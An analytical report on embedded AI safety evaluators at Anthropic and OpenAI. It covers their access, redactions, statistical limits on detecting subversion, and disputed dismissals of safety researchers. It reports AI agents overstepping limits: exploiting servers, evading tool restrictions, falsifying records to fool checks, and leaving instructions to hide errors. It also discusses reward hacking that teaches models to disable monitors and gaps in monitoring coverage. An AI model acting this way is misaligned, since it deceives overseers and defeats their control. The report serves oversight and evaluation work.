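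Confidential information is harder to protect when it is also the evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies use such clauses routinely, but their effect on a safety evaluation depends on who decides what counts as confidential. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

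In May Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review altogether, but on 15 October it announced terms for METR much closer to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as legally privileged information.

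METR may also describe the nature of each redaction and say whether it considers the redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the hidden material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This partly answers the objection that evaluators learn little from nervous employees, but encouragement alone does not protect an employee who reveals a serious problem.

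According to UA.News, METR's terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. In mid-October METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier, and its access was close to an employee's.

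Accenture was therefore not in that tier, although a month earlier Anthropic had promised it access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic may have intended to widen Faculty's access as the work progressed. But at that point, six people from a nonprofit had more access than the evaluator for which Anthropic and Accenture were planning to spend billions. If Anthropic also treated Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty would need its approval to publish. Anthropic could then block reports from the evaluator that it pays and whose parent company has the most business to lose.

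### What METR has examined since September

Anthropic said in September that it would soon announce more evaluators. It expects developers eventually to work with several at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. By mid-October, Anthropic had added METR and SecureBio and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Most of the findings published by early November came from METR, whose access and freedom to publish varied between projects.

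| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published 22 September | The model before its release | Could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, office space and staff | Limited redactions, which METR can describe and dispute |
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto publication |
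| Study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, published 5 November | Internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information |

The embedded team has the broadest access, but it is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more capable. METR can use AI agents to read more of this material, but it would then face the errors and omissions that the Hugging Face investigators found in their agents' work. Six people could still check a few important commitments thoroughly if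 they did not try to review everything.

METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 had a much narrower scope. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluation focused on whether the model could accelerate AI research and development, and that METR explicitly excluded the model's alignment from its summary. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model before release might wrongly assume that METR had judged it safe in general.

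METR was also investigating Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, but its list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on them. In the meantime, Anthropic disclosed other misbehaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

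Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins and said the ones it had identified so far had minimal effects. It withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without this information the public cannot check Anthropic's judgement of the cases' severity. Evaluators with access to the full records could check it and publish their own judgement without naming the organisations.

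The November study gives the clearest evidence so far of what an outsider can learn from Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. He added that the work had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, so its results do not test the terms Anthropic announced in October.

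METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Embedded evaluators are supposed to find discrepancies like this, and nobody could have established this one from public documents. The discrepancy does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

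METR was less certain about the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and its best guess was that AI itself had caused much of the acceleration. It found no convincing evidence that shortages of data or computing power, or difficulties in improving algorithms, would slow progress significantly within a year. But it warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and that its view of the obstacles had changed during the assessment.

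METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

The worry about a road map is serious, because faster progress at other companies would worsen the risk that METR was describing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, with no ties to METR, read the full report under the same duty of confidentiality and say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. The public would then no longer depend on METR's judgement alone, and the redacted material would stay secret.

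A few days after the study appeared, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross one of its thresholds for autonomy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that the company could not be confident of this, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. The two judgements do not strictly conflict, because METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability. METR can publish its disagreement with such a decision, but Anthropic decides whether its threshold has been crossed.

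## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into tiers, but OpenAI gave each assessor a separate task and access to suit it.

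According to the announcement, which Zvi quotes, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. These can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and discussions with the responsible staff. In the table below, "not reported" marks terms that press accounts of the agreements do not mention.

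| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Look for misaligned behaviour in training; test OpenAI's monitoring again (agreed only provisionally) | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitor and debug training runs, and improve alignment |
| Scope | Four claims, for particular models and periods | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for the alignment work | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves | "Deep access" to internal models and systems; limits not reported |
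| Access to staff | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI approves | Not reported |
| Duration | Four months; start date not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Funding | Not reported | METR takes no funding from AI companies | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings as the work progresses, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

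ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the evaluations that OpenAI runs on a model's alignment after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce can spot a missing test by comparing OpenAI's evaluations with its own ideas about what could go wrong. It would have a harder time discovering that OpenAI had tried a test, disliked the results and dropped it, unless an approved document or researcher mentioned this.

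Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. Goodfire has no such claim to test. It will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make improvements. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

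How OpenAI's assessors are funded matters because, as NPR reported in September, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its published rules say that it removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation, and that it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These rules do not address an assessor's own interest in having OpenAI renew its agreement.

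### METR's scope and its October proposal

METR's alignment assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a model high scores on practice tasks, so it can also strengthen undetected cheating. METR can query checkpoints from the run, read rollouts (records of the model's attempts at tasks), and inspect what OpenAI's monitors recorded about misaligned behaviour. It can set its own priorities within the run and revise its searches as it learns more, so it has more freedom to look for blind spots than the Hugging Face investigators had with their seven agreed questions.

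The assessment could also help show whether training reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, a question those investigators had no mandate to examine. METR could compare checkpoints from the run to see whether a habit such as tampering with a scorer became more common, then use the rollouts to see whether tampering had earned high scores. But if OpenAI built the model on an earlier one that already had the habit, METR would see the habit at the first checkpoint and have no records explaining where it came from.

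METR had wanted to do more, and in October it published a proposal for alignment assessments that would estimate the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive" than this proposal. METR had said that outside researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

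Access to the training code and simulation tools would help METR establish causes. Suppose tampering rises from 1% of attempts to 6% during the run, and METR sees that the rise began when OpenAI added a new batch of tasks. The tasks may have caused the rise, or the model may have become skilled enough to tamper. With the training code, METR could train a small model with and without those tasks and compare the results. With the simulation tools, it could put the original model back in the same situation, change one detail and see what the model does. Neither the code nor the tools appear in the list of access OpenAI published for this assessment, though the list may be incomplete. OpenAI also says assessors can receive source code where an evaluation needs it.

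Evidence from a single training run also can't support a conclusion about all of OpenAI's agents. The largest run is a sensible place to start, since it probably produces one of the company's most capable models. But a smaller run could produce a model that behaves worse, and agents based on different models can work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of monitoring, following the test of OpenAI's monitors in the summer. If the final scope includes the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in that test, METR will be able to check OpenAI's claim that it has patched them.

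### The terms of Apollo Research's pilot

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess, in two stages, four claims about subversion, which Apollo Research defines as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. The team will publish one report on whether training encouraged subversion, and another on evaluations, internal use, and whether subversive reasoning can be detected. Each report will describe the team's methods, conclusions and limitations, including anything the team could not assess.

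OpenAI's claims are worded slightly differently from those Apollo Research proposed in October. Apollo wanted developers to be able to claim that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas OpenAI's version is that it "would be detectable". If a model wrote its plans in plain English in a log that nobody read, OpenAI's version would be true and Apollo's false. The change may be unintentional, because OpenAI also says that Apollo will assess whether the company's safeguards would detect such behaviour. But the difference matters in practice, because METR and Redwood estimated in the summer that up to a quarter of the traffic from OpenAI's most capable internal agents was not eligible for monitoring.

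OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It also selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone outside that group approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee who believed a manager had misled the assessors would therefore have to let the company know they were talking, though someone who only wanted to correct a technical detail would have little reason to mind. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

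OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will find this hard to check without seeing what OpenAI withheld. The exception for technical infeasibility could matter as much as the one for intellectual property. OpenAI had given a similar reason for not collecting the rest of the Hugging Face transcripts, which turned out to contain most of the relevant activity. A company can therefore fail to provide important records because it sincerely but wrongly believes they aren't worth the effort of collecting.

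OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers could therefore learn that Apollo had found one of the claims false, but have to trust its judgement of evidence they couldn't see. When OpenAI withholds information from Apollo itself, nobody outside the company can judge that information.

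The rule on what employees say also limits what Apollo can publish. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off on one group of machines for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it confirms the gap from the machines' records, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If the records are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than publishing nothing, but readers may not learn what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and a careful evaluator would want to confirm such a statement anyway. But it also gives OpenAI a lot of influence over whether Apollo can publish evidence that only OpenAI's staff can supply.

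The pilot follows some of Apollo's recommendations in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, since it has specific claims to test and will end in public reports. Apollo also warned there that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI has promised the team tools and computing power, but the reported terms don't require it to change or delay anything because of Apollo's findings. The pilot also limits access to records and staff, so it falls short of the "employee-equivalent access" that Apollo called necessary in September, and at four months it doesn't provide the persistent access that Apollo asked for in October. According to UA.News, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. That seems fair as long as OpenAI later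 grants those rights.

### What would refute each claim

To refute the claim that training did not encourage subversion, Apollo would need to find training that rewarded a model for undermining a safeguard. For example, a task might require a model to make a program run faster while a monitor records the model's actions. If switching off the monitor also speeds up the program, and the scorer rewards speed, training will teach the model to switch off monitors even though nobody intended it to. Apollo could find the flaw in the task's code, use the reward records to check whether the model had exploited it, and query later checkpoints to see whether the behaviour had spread to other tasks.

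The terms give Apollo much of what it needs for this. According to UA.News, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI also promises records of interventions in training. This covers most of what Apollo wants outsiders to examine in what it calls a training-run assessment, including how the developer responded to warning signs. The main weakness is that someone has to decide which data are relevant. If OpenAI decides, it will tend to leave out the tasks it has no reason to suspect, which is where a blind spot is most likely.

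OpenAI has already disclosed that, during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News. This does not establish that training rewarded the behaviour, but it is an obvious case for Apollo to examine. The result could depend on which models the assessment covers, because an assessment limited to a different model might find nothing wrong and leave this case unexplained.

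The claim about evaluations is that strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion. A single clear case of subversion in a fair test would refute it. Apollo will see OpenAI's evaluation results and have the tools and computing power to run its own tests on selected models, so it does not have to assume that OpenAI's tests are strong enough. Access is probably not the main difficulty in checking this claim.

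Rare behaviour and evaluation awareness are harder to deal with. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After they trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of trials, there is about a 67% chance that 100 independent trials will include no misbehaviour. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test could pass any number of trials.

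OpenAI's evaluations have since missed new kinds of failure, which is another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to develop new evaluations. Apollo also has some stake in the tests it will review, because it helped design some of OpenAI's earlier ones. It may know their weaknesses better than anyone else, but it may also share the assumptions behind them.

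Supporting the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use would take a complete set of records, because any missing record could show an attempt that refutes it. For the first stage of the work, OpenAI has promised access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo would also need the unflagged records and an independent way to check that none were missing. Chen and colleagues point out that evaluators have to examine everything an agent did, not just the outcome. If they looked only at the outcome, an agent that switched off a monitor for a minute and then completed its task would appear well behaved.

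Apollo and OpenAI also have to agree on what counts as internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a benchmark test, and a few falsified their records to deceive automated checks. If tests count as internal use and those checks count as control mechanisms, the claim is already false for the models involved. It could still be true of other models, or of the same models during ordinary work. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A model can escape control without trying to subvert it, but Apollo would still have good reason to ask for the records of all 80 incidents.

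The remaining claim is that subversive reasoning would be detectable. Apollo could refute it by finding a model that subverted a safeguard while its written reasoning looked innocent or, if the claim also covers OpenAI's safeguards, by finding clear subversive reasoning that the monitors missed. OpenAI's list of flagged behaviour would help little, since it contains only what the monitors noticed. A better test would be to train a copy of a model to subvert safeguards in a closed environment, then see whether its reasoning reveals this and whether the monitors respond. Apollo will have access to models, reasoning and monitoring systems, but it is unclear from the reported terms whether it can train its own models. Even if the monitors caught the copy, a model that learned to subvert safeguards by itself might hide its reasoning better than one trained to do so.

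### How many records an assessor would have to read

Suppose that one in every 100,000 records of a model's internal use shows an attempt at subversion, and that an assessor reads a random sample. If *p* is the proportion of records that show an attempt and *n* is the number of records in the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is 0.00001. With a sample of 10,000 records, the assessor would have about a 9.5% chance of finding an attempt, and so would probably find nothing even though the claim was false. To raise that chance to 95%, the assessor would need to read about 300,000 records.

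This assumes that the assessor recognises every attempt. An assessor who misses half of them would notice an attempt in only one record in 200,000, and would need twice as many records for the same chance of finding one.

| Records in the sample | Chance of finding an attempt if the reader catches every case | Chance if the reader misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 39% |
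| 300,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 600,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Six people could not read this much themselves. Over four months, or about 85 working days, each person would have to read about 20 records a day to cover 10,000, or nearly 600 a day to cover 300,000. A single record from a long task can run to millions of tokens. Apollo would therefore have to use AI to do most of the reading.

An AI reader also raises false alarms. If OpenAI had ten million records, then at the rate assumed here, about 100 of them would show an attempt. A reader that missed half the attempts and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 1,000 would flag about 50 real attempts and 10,000 innocent records. The team would have to check about 200 flagged records for each real attempt. Searching all ten million records this way would still be much better than reading a small sample by hand, because it would almost certainly find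 at least one of the 100 attempts if the reader's misses were independent.

If the assessor read 300,000 random records without error and found no attempts, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one record in 100,000 showed an attempt. Ten million records could still contain nearly 100 attempts. A careful report would state that upper limit rather than say there were no attempts.

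These figures do not hold if the company picks the sample, because the formula assumes that every record has an equal chance of selection. Suppose the attempts all occur in tasks that last several days, and OpenAI supplies 300,000 records of short coding sessions. The chance of finding an attempt is then zero instead of 95%, and a larger sample of the same kind would not help. OpenAI might choose short records because they are easier to collect, without intending to hide anything. If it supplied records that its monitors had flagged, the assessor might find attempts much faster than with a random sample, but finding none would not be reliable evidence about the remaining records.

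The limits on models and periods have the same effect. If Apollo's agreed period starts in November, a subversion attempt in October cannot appear in its sample. Apollo can draw a valid conclusion about November, but not about whether OpenAI's models have ever attempted subversion. To do better, it would need a full index of internal use and the freedom to choose the records itself. It could then read every record of the longest tasks, where an attempt might be more likely, and a random sample of the others.

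### Whether Altman kept his promise

Critics of the agreements argue that Altman promised employee-like access but OpenAI gave the assessors much narrower access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. An employee would struggle to do their job if they could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and could not read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of their teams.

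Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, wrote that embedded auditing would succeed only if auditors had the same access as employees and were not simply "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. His main objection is that someone hired to test four claims can test them well and still miss a problem unrelated to them, whereas employees hear about problems outside their own work.

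OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". This is a reasonable defence of the agreements as checks on particular claims. Many employees probably can't query unreleased checkpoints or read the rewards from a training run, so the assessors may see more than ordinary employees in those respects.

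The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but it's a weaker defence of the promise of employee-like access. Employees have access to internal discussion and colleagues, and the assessors have much less of both than an employee doing similar work. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR broader access a month earlier. According to ITPro, OpenAI has also said that its terms will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Conversations that nobody has approved in advance are among the most useful things it could offer for that purpose.

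Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the voluntary White House Accord and did not mention the promise. OpenAI can satisfy the Accord without giving anyone employee-like access. Korbak may be right that OpenAI has given up on Altman's larger promise, but the announcement alone does not establish this, since OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and Altman set no deadline. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to let at least one independent team read internal discussions, speak privately with staff OpenAI had not selected, and follow problems beyond the models and periods agreed in advance.

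## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, after Altman had promised employee-like access but before the company made its first agreements with assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him he was being dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Whichever account is true, the dismissals affect evaluators' work, because evaluators rely on people like Korbak to explain a company's records.

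### The leak inquiry

Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang and others, on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that some staff at AI companies spent the summer of 2026 discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

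On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Journal broke the news.

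The researchers responded on 8 October with posts on X and a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described.

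Each researcher reports a different reason for the dismissal, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | OpenAI's reply to the Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood | How he communicated with METR | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; work with other companies on monitorability | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked secrets | Same reply |
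| Wang | Safety work; promoted the idea of "pacing" AI development | Accessing an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem |

Neither side disputes that OpenAI investigated a leak, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, or that some of the researchers used disappearing messages. Wang acknowledges opening a sensitive email addressed to an executive. She says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked to have that access removed nearly a year earlier, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

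OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke company policies and whether their advocacy influenced the decision to dismiss them. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier post that gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism. In it, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, but the post doesn't show that OpenAI still tolerated criticism when it dismissed the researchers.

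Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Any messages that have disappeared can't clear the researchers or prove a leak. OpenAI may have other evidence, but employers often have good legal and ethical reasons to keep such evidence private. Even all the evidence might not reveal the motive, because a company can punish a real violation more severely when the employee is a critic.

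The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which was among the assessors it announced in November.

### What employees know that records leave out

An evaluator can request a document only if they know, or can guess, that it exists, and an employee can tell them about one they would have missed. For example, an engineer might mention that the team keeps a separate spreadsheet of monitoring failures because the official system is slow to update. Without that information, an evaluator who asked for "monitoring records" might receive only the official ones, even if nobody lied.

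Employees can also explain which rules their colleagues ignore. Suppose a safety framework requires a senior officer to approve every risk report. Every report is signed, so the company appears to comply, but an employee may know that the officer signs within minutes because the release date is already fixed. Tests that the company dropped are even harder to find, because they leave no results and the plans for them may survive only in old drafts that an evaluator has no reason to open.

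OpenAI's release of GPT-4 Omni in May 2024 shows how such information can be relevant to a safety commitment. According to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post report carried by Press Herald, employees warned that the company had rushed its safety tests to meet the launch date, and an OpenAI representative said it had "squeezed" them into a week. In the Post's view, this undermined OpenAI's 2023 safety pledge to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The test results alone would not have shown that staff thought the schedule was too short.

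Employees can also be mistaken, hold grudges or know only their own part of the company. An evaluator should therefore treat what they say as a lead and look for records or other witnesses to confirm it.

### How fear biases the evidence

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and afraid to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but there is good reason to expect some fear among staff even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. As Understanding AI argues, a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong incentives to deny it, so a denial can't reassure staff much. They know that three colleagues, at least two of whom worked with outsiders, lost their jobs, and they don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

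OpenAI did not name the rule that the researchers broke, so an employee who considers telling an evaluator about a faulty monitor has to guess whether the conversation is safe. If they guess wrong, they could lose their job, while speaking mostly benefits other people. Naming the rule would at least have let staff avoid breaking it. The vagueness probably discourages more conversations than OpenAI needs to prevent in order to protect its secrets.

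If employees are afraid to speak, an evaluator could be less likely to hear about a problem. If *k* employees know about a problem and each has a chance *q* of mentioning it, independently of the others, the chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The table compares a company where each employee has a 30% chance of mentioning the problem with one where fear has reduced that chance to 3%.

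| Chance that each employee speaks | Evaluator hears if 3 people know | Evaluator hears if 20 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 9% | 46% |

Fear also makes silence less informative. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem known to three people exists, then interviews all three and hears nothing about it. The evaluator should lower that estimate to about 26% in the more open company, but only to about 48% in the fearful one. This calculation is too optimistic because employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. One dismissal can silence everyone who knows about a problem.

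The resulting bias favours the company, because staff have more reason to fear dismissal for criticising its safeguards than for praising them. Those who still speak may be people with savings, another job offer or a grievance, and they may not work on the systems the evaluator most needs to understand. Staff who worry about an investigation may also stop discussing problems on Slack. An evaluator with full access to internal messages would then find fewer complaints and might wrongly conclude that there were fewer problems.

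Fear among employees hinders compliance checks less than it hinders the search for blind spots, because evaluators can do much of the compliance work from records. A blind spot may come to light only because someone volunteers that something is odd, which frightened employees are least likely to do. Wang said after the Journal's investigation that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

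### Whom the law lets employees tell

California's SB 53, which the Midas Project invoked in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting serious dangers or violations of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators, even those who work in the company's offices at its invitation.

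The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintains servers and notices that a monitor has stopped working might not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Because the law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, breaking a commitment in a framework can count as a violation. A doubt that the employee can't yet turn into an allegation may not meet this standard, but an evaluator looking for blind spots often needs to hear such doubts.

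SB 53 thus protects a more drastic step than the one evaluators want employees to take. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An employee who now reports a problem to him may be helping him sue their employer. Many people who would informally tell METR about an unreliable monitor would not report it to him.

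The law could still help an employee who reported a danger to a manager and then lost their job. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That requirement would test a company's explanation far better than an exchange of public statements can. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, but does not require them to pass those reports to evaluators.

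Federal proposals have also focused on reports to government. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's employment and severance agreements could penalise staff who went to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI to show that its agreements allowed such reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to approach any government agency and that it had voided its non-disparagement terms. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The original text of the bill would protect reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people within the company who can deal with the problem, but it does not list private evaluators either.

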